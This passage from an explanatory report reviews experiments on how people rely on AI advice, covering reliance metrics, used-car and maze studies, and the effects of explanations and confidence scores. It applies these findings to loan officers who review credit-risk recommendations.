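| Only the cases where the first decision was right and the AI wrong, or the reverse | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
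| All first disagreements | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |

The review uses more than one of these. Its description of the traditional view counts every wrong final decision that follows wrong advice, as in the first row, but its list of formulas divides by all first disagreements. A supplier could therefore report over-reliance of 10% and a critic 65% for the same 100 decisions, so a lender's requirement should include the formula.

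Five of the experiments measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. A display that led people to ignore all advice would look perfect by that measure.

The two ratios also help show whether the officer and the AI do better together than either does alone, which is how Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance. The officer beats the AI only if they keep more right answers when the advice is wrong than they lose by rejecting right advice. Here they keep 7 and lose 8, so their final accuracy is 79%, one point below the AI's 80%. The officer beats their own first decisions if the advice leads them to correct more mistakes than it causes, and here they correct 12 and make 3 new ones. The advice helped the officer, but the lender would have got slightly better decisions by always following the AI.

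### An experiment with used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people rely on advice more appropriately when they can see more of what it is based on. The 240 participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had determined the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice.

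The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, which assessed every car three times. It was given the asking price each time, along with only the photographs the first time, only the specifications the second, and both the third. The third assessment was the overall advice. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that this advice was right for 12 of each participant's 16 cars (75%).

Each of four groups of 60 people saw a different display. The design was concurrent, so the experiment can't provide RAIR or RSR, but it can show how often people followed right advice and overruled wrong advice. The last column in the table is the rate at which they followed right advice minus the rate at which they followed wrong advice. It would be zero for people who couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

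| Display | Accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Gap in following, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 12 |
| Overall advice and the two separate assessments | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 8 |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 12 |
| All three assessments, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 13 |
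| Always following the advice | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Accuracy was five points higher with the fullest display than with the overall advice alone, a statistically significant difference. But participants mainly followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, which a study that measured only accuracy would have missed. The gap between how often they followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice grew by only about one point, well within sampling error.

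Mishra and colleagues make the same point by comparing the two changes. People followed right advice 9.6 points more often and overruled wrong advice 8.4 points less often. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.88, and it would have been 1 if people had become equally more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy still improved because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the ratio would have had to reach 3 before the losses cancelled out the gains.

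Every group would have done better by always following the AI. In about 21% of all judgements, participants overruled advice that was right, and in about 10% they overruled advice that was wrong, so they introduced about two errors for every one they corrected. But no group judged the cars without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the advice itself helped.

The four groups differed clearly in how often they followed right advice, but the differences in how often they overruled wrong advice could have been due to chance. But when Mishra and colleagues combined the groups with and without explanations, showing the separate assessments significantly reduced how often people overruled wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

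Showing people the separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications made almost no difference when the two disagreed. When they agreed, people followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Yet agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed.

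A lender could cause the same problem by showing a loan officer separate scores for income and credit history. As with explainers that agree, matching scores are little evidence that the model is right if they share errors. Before adding such a display, the lender should use past loans to check whether the model is right more often when the scores match.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

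The used-car results seem contradictory. With the fullest display, participants followed about 65% of the wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. But they would have been more accurate if they had followed all the advice, which suggests under-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces such contradictions to the usual definition, which judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose an officer has good reason to think some advice is 90% likely to be right, follows it, and the borrower defaults. The usual definition counts this as over-reliance, although following the advice was sensible. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each case, but doesn't know the outcome.

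They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, and divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}$$

R is the ideal decision-maker's score, and B is the person's actual score. R<sup>m</sup> is the score the person would get by following the AI equally often, but in the best-chosen cases. R<sub>0</sub> is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always ignoring it. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

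Suppose officers and the AI disagree about 100 applications, 60 from salaried people and 40 from self-employed people. Each decision is yes or no, so one side must be right. The AI is right for 48 of the salaried applicants and 12 of the self-employed ones. Always following it therefore gives 60 right decisions, and always ignoring it gives 40. Someone who knew these rates would follow the AI only for salaried applicants and get 76 right.

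| Officer | Follows the AI for | Share followed | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | All salaried, no self-employed | 60% | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 60% of each group | 60% | 52 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | All salaried, half of the self-employed | 80% | 68 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Carla | 80% of each group | 80% | 56 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always follows | Everyone | 100% | 60 | 1 | 0 |

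Ana follows the AI exactly as often as she should, but she chooses the cases so badly that she would do better if she always followed it. Like the officer whose trust had poor resolution, she doesn't distinguish between salaried and self-employed applicants, so telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not help. Ben already knows where the AI is weak and only needs to follow it less often in those cases.

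Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and most of their shortfall was discrimination loss. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgement. Such an experiment can't show whether people and AI work well together.

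In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others saw it only after making their own. Deciding first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. So if a lender tests loan officers by having them decide before they see the score, but shows them the score at once in practice, they may behave differently from how they did in the test.

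This method can also account for how serious each mistake is, which accuracy and the two ratios ignore. Suppose approving a loan that defaults costs the lender ten times as much as refusing a sound one. The lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 9%. An officer who follows advice to refuse applicants with a 20% risk will turn away four good borrowers for every bad one, but this costs the lender less than approving them all. The ratios would count most of these refusals as mistakes.

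The main difficulty is estimating the ideal score. If no two applications are alike, the tester has only one outcome for each and can't tell how likely the AI was to be right. Treating the known outcomes as certainties assumes the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them, which sets the standard too high. Grouping similar applications gives a lower, more cautious estimate. Guo and colleagues used the higher estimate for their main results and found that their conclusions also held with the lower one. A lender running this test should calculate both estimates.

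The method also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's. It doesn't cover an officer who responds to a high risk score by offering a smaller loan.

### How far the results apply to loan officers

Experiments on reliance need more data than they seem to, because few cases count towards each ratio. In the invented test of 100 loans, RSR depends on only ten. With 7 of those 10 right answers kept, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes about 80 such cases, or 800 loans at the same rate. For the usual 80% chance of detecting that a new explanation has lowered RSR from 0.7 to 0.6, an experiment needs about 360 such cases in each group.

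The test also needs varied cases. In the used-car experiment, accuracy varied a lot between cars but hardly at all between participants. All the results for wrong advice came from 16 listings, so a different 16 might have given different results, and adding participants would not solve this. A lender should give its officers different sets of past applications rather than the same few dozen.

Study participants usually have little to lose from a wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone a fixed £2.50, however well they judged the cars. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer, so a perfect score on 16 questions earned an extra €1.92. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when getting the right answer matters more to them. Loan officers who are held responsible for defaults may therefore check advice more carefully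 than these participants did. If a lender pays officers in a test according to their decisions, it should deduct more for mistakes that cost the lender more.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or crowd workers, with an average of 309 participants. In seven of them, the AI was simulated. People can only catch an AI's errors if they know something about the task, and many of these participants didn't. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only about 55% of the time before seeing any advice. Results from crowd workers can't show whether experienced officers would overrule wrong advice more successfully or overrule right advice out of misplaced confidence.

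Error rates in experiments are often unrealistic too. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them. This is an efficient way to study how people respond to wrong advice, but it makes overall accuracy a poor guide to what would happen in practice.

In the used-car study, the benefit of the fullest display depended on how often the AI was right. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and participants had still followed right and wrong advice at the rates they did in the study, the display would have raised their accuracy by 7.8 points instead of 5.1. With an AI that was right half the time, the gain would have been 0.6 points, and with one that was right less than about 47% of the time, the display would have made decisions worse.

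A lender can include extra AI errors in its test to get enough cases, then weight the results by the error rate it expects in real use. This assumes that officers would behave the same way if errors were rarer, which may not be true. The lender should therefore also run some sessions at the real error rate. In those sessions, it should tell officers how the loans turned out, as they would eventually learn at work. Participants in the used-car study got no such feedback.

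## How explanations change reliance, and which designs help

An explanation helps a loan officer tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice if it widens the gap between how often the officer follows each. In many experiments, explanations have instead made people follow both kinds more often, which improves decisions only if the advice is good.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

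Early studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of these studies, and in every one the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, on loan defaults, the AI's help closed only 68% of the gap between people's unaided score and the AI's. When the AI does better alone, anything that persuades people to follow it will make them more accurate, even if it tells them nothing about the case.

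Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted important words in the review or gave a short argument for the answer. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

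On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either the AI or people alone, but explanations never significantly improved accuracy further. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by people did no better than computed ones on the beer reviews.

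The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to be wary from seeing such obvious errors.

Among participants who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, only 5% mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% mentioned using them to read faster.

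### A model that people can read

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's whole formula helps people notice when it goes wrong. They asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight, while others saw a black box.

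People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did, even though following the model would have made them more accurate.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the formula could have worked out why, yet they corrected the price less than participants who saw only a black box.

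Two further experiments suggest that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

A lender could try a similar note, such as "Few past applicants asked to borrow a full year's income." To show this note, the software only needs to detect that the application is rare, not that the score is wrong.

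A readable model may still help if its errors follow a pattern that people can learn. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and Bohlen, 2026) reports a 42-person pilot in which participants significantly outperformed a readable model that made systematic errors. They did equally well with a conversational assistant and a simpler question-and-answer one. But every participant had one of these assistants, so the pilot doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

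### Results across many studies

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. In a video task in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), the AI's answers significantly improved performance only when they came with accurate explanations, and inaccurate explanations were worse than none. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), the AI's predictions helped just as much without explanations. When the researchers took the AI away, participants did no better than at the start, so the explanations had not taught them the task.

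*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, combines the results of many such studies to compare AI advice with and without explanations. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that the analysis covered 44 studies from only nine papers, and that explanations worked better for text than for data in tables, which is discouraging for lenders because loan applications consist mostly of tabular data.

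*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants. It compares decisions made with explained AI advice to decisions made without any help, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

Mishra and colleagues report that in the 106 experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed, pairs of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI, so this doesn't mean that the AI made people worse. But if the AI is the better of the two, a lender needs a reason other than accuracy to put an officer in the loop, such as the EU's requirement for human oversight or the officer's ability to hear an objection.

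Changes designed to improve reliance also have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis classify the effects as positive in seven of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance in their review, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. Users' knowledge may explain some of the variation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which showing each feature's contribution worked best for people who already knew something about the task.

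### Why people don't check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. Many explanations don't change that balance, because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. To check an argument about a law question, for example, people have to read the same passage they would read to answer the question themselves.

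In a simplified version of this account, an officer checks the advice if:

$$p\times d\times L>c$$

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, L is the benefit of catching it, and c is the time and effort checking takes. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, checking reveals half of the mistakes, and catching one saves the officer an hour later. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. A good explanation makes checking faster or more likely to reveal a mistake. If an explanation does neither, it is sensible for the officer to ignore it.

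Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route did not significantly reduce over-reliance on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often. Those mazes were hard to solve, but checking whether the drawn route crossed a wall was much easier. A list of written directions, such as "left, up, right", didn't help, presumably because following it was slow. People also followed wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

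In the most obvious version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the true rate of over-reliance could still be about 6%.

The last study measured how much pay people would give up to see the drawn route. They gave up about 17 more credits, out of a possible 100, on medium mazes than on small ones, as the account predicts.

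These studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Users can tell that an answer is wrong if its route goes through a wall, but they can't confirm from an attribution chart that a borrower will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from explanations like SHAP whether a prediction is true. Their studies also used perfectly accurate explanations, whereas those from real explainers may contain errors.

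### Explanations that an officer can verify

The drawn route was useful because it let people check whether the AI's answer was right, a quality Fok and Weld call verifiability. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim independently than on whether they get an explanation.

An officer can verify some of the inputs to a loan score. Suppose the attribution gives the size of the loan as the main reason for the venture applicant's high risk. The officer opens the application form and finds that the applicant asked for $9,200, but someone entered it as $92,000. The check takes less than a minute and shows that the score is based on the wrong amount. If the applicant did ask for $92,000, no document can show whether they would default.

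The lender can make each reason easier to check by showing it beside the document it came from. This takes little of the officer's time and suits anyone with access to the file, including applicants, who know their own income and debts better than the lender does. It may be most helpful to people who don't enjoy hard thinking. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the difference between people with and without the drawn route was smaller among those who enjoyed hard thinking more.

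This design helps only with mistakes that the file can reveal. A lender should check how many of its past errors came from wrong data before expecting the design to prevent many bad decisions.

### Deciding first or waiting

Another approach is to make it harder to accept an AI's advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such measures, called cognitive forcing, in 2021. For example, the software can make people enter their own decision before they see the AI's, or make them wait for the advice.

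According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but also how often they followed right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose the design its officers preferred might therefore reject the one that worked best.

The extra time depends on the design. A 30-second wait would add ten minutes a day for an officer who handles 20 applications. Deciding before seeing the score takes longer, because the officer has to assess every application properly. Officers may also learn to enter any answer to reveal the score, so the lender should record how long their first decisions take and how often those decisions are right.

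Deciding first suits officers who can judge an application without help. In the apartment experiments, people were better at correcting a readable model after making their own estimates. But in the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who decided first became slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. For a new officer whose first decision is little better than a guess, training would probably be a better use of the time.

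*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the same research by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people who enjoy hard thinking less over-rely on AI more. A lender could use past decisions to find which officers accept wrong advice most often, and require only those officers to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice.

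### Evidence for and against each decision

In 2023, Miller proposed that AI systems should stop recommending a decision. Under this proposal, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system would instead give the evidence for and against each possible decision and leave the person to weigh it (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*).

For the venture applicant, income, age and the purpose of the loan would count in favour of approval, while the size of the loan and renting would count against it. The two reasons against add 45 percentage points of risk and the three in favour remove only 14, but a plain list would make approval look like the stronger case because it has more reasons. The display therefore has to show how much each reason counts, although a chart that does so will look a lot like a recommendation.

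Bansal and colleagues tested a similar design that showed evidence for the two most likely answers but still gave the AI's recommendation. In their pilot, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But in the main study, people were no more accurate with it than with evidence for one answer, and fewer rated it useful.

They also tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, which can happen when people doubt the AI's answer but can't work out a better one.

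Bansal and colleagues point out that removing the recommendation could also lose the time that advice saves. This design therefore suits an experienced loan officer with time to weigh a difficult case, such as a large business loan, better than someone processing routine applications.

### Stating how sure the AI is

A confidence score takes the least effort to use of these designs, since an officer can read it in a second. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, it worked as well as every kind of explanation they tried. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the AI's confidence, about a quarter described a threshold below which they distrusted the AI, usually between 80% and 100%.

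Such a rule works only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was poorly calibrated, so they corrected its confidence scores with separate data. A lender can do the same with repayment records. Even then, an officer can't use the scores to spot cases in which the AI is confident but wrong.

A loan officer who sees a credit score should also see how uncertain it is, for example through a range of plausible values. A 40% probability of default doesn't show whether the estimate is based on thousands of similar borrowers or on three. A range suits routine work and new officers because it takes little time or expertise to use, but the lender should check that officers understand what it means.

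### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give fluent reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, who judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that its advice was right 80% of the time. The table shows three of the five displays that every participant used.

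| Display | Group | Accuracy | Wrong decisions where the AI was wrong | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Tutors | 69.6% | 51.6% | 6.7 |
| No AI | Online participants | 71.4% | 53.6% | 7.2 |
| Advice only | Tutors | 70.3% | 66.0% | 5.9 |
| Advice only | Online participants | 74.2% | 75.5% | 6.9 |
| Advice with written reasons | Tutors | 72.6% | 75.0% | 10.3 |
| Advice with written reasons | Online participants | 74.8% | 79.7% | 11.9 |

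Written reasons made tutors follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging from their averages, they followed right advice about 79% of the time without reasons and 85% with them, and wrong advice about 66% of the time without reasons and 75% with them. Accuracy did not significantly improve, and each case took more than 70% longer. Highlighting the important words in the tutor's response also took more time without significantly improving accuracy.

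The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the online participants, but they also rejected more right advice and were less accurate overall. Everyone would have done better by always following the AI. People who argue for giving AI advice to experts usually assume that the experts will catch its mistakes. A lender should therefore test whether its experienced officers overrule the AI in the right cases.

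Adding sources may help people more than adding reasons. In a 2025 study of how people answer questions with a language model, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that people over-relied less on the model when its answers listed sources. However, Warren and colleagues note that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from seeing the names of credible sources, which Kim and colleagues had vetted. If so, a model that cited a respectable source for a false claim could increase over-reliance.

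Contradictions can help too. Mishra and colleagues report that inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. A contradiction is a visible sign that something is wrong, so a lender should be careful about editing the model's text to make it read more smoothly. Editing could remove the contradiction without correcting the mistake.

### A fact-checking experiment

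In an experiment published in January 2026, Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They had 208 people each assess eight claims with the help of a language model, whose verdicts were right for half of the claims. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same page. They could use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw the model's reasons for its verdict, and another saw what raised or lowered its certainty.

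| Display | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap in points | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 | 55% |

People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Explanations reduced checking, with fewer people opening every document. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

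This is encouraging evidence for putting documents on the same page, but not a direct test, because every group had the documents. Choosing more research was also easier than overruling the model, since participants didn't have to find the right answer themselves. In contrast, a loan officer who asks for more documents delays the loan and still has to decide.

In this experiment, the certainty percentages strongly influenced people even though they did not indicate whether a verdict was right. People used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. A lender that displays an untested confidence score could lead people to make the same mistake.

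Participants who reported more trust in the system also used its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.43, so trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people did so. Those with more trust also tended to use the explanations more and check the evidence in the documents less.

### When the advice is rarely wrong

The AI was wrong in 16% to 50% of cases in the experiments on reviews, law questions, mazes, tutoring and fact-checking. Today's best models make far fewer mistakes on many tasks, so the older results may not fully apply to them.

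The tendency to follow explained advice whether it is right or wrong seems to occur with strong models as well as weak ones. It appeared with the small language models that Bansal and colleagues used in 2020, with GPT-4 in the tutoring study, and with GPT-5.1 in the used-car experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that fluent, confident language makes errors harder to notice, so better writing could strengthen the effect.

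But the consequences change as the AI improves. Suppose officers make 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and, whatever the AI's accuracy, follow 95% of its right advice and 65% of its wrong advice.

| AI's accuracy | Errors from rejecting right advice | Errors from following wrong advice | Officers' total errors | Errors if they always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
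| 99% | 495 | 65 | 560 | 100 |

With the weaker AI, the officers prevent more errors than they cause. With the stronger one, the same behaviour makes decisions much worse, and most of the errors come from rejecting correct advice.

This matters most for cognitive forcing, which makes people reject more advice, both right and wrong. Suppose it leads officers to reject one more in every hundred right recommendations. With the weaker AI, that adds 80 errors, so it helps only if it prevents more than 80 of the 1,300 errors caused by following wrong advice. With the stronger AI, it adds 99 errors and can prevent at most 65.

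Harm depends on who the errors affect as well as how many there are. If all 65 wrong decisions affect self-employed applicants, for example, the lender may be treating that group unfairly. It would make sense to require extra checks only for that group and for unusual applications.

People are also less likely to check when mistakes are rare. In the earlier example, checking was worth up to six minutes when the advice was wrong 20% of the time, but only 18 seconds when it was wrong 1% of the time. At that lower rate, an officer who handles 20 applications a day would see about one wrong recommendation a week, and might not learn that it was wrong until the borrower defaulted years later. A lender could mix in past applications with known errors to see whether officers still notice them, as long as these tests can't affect a real applicant.

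Loan advice may never become as reliable as advice on questions that already have an answer. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that no model can reliably predict from the application. Even if a perfectly calibrated model estimates a 20% risk of default for each of 100 applicants, about 20 of them will default. The experiments with a fallible AI may therefore stay relevant longer for lending than for fact-checking or legal questions.
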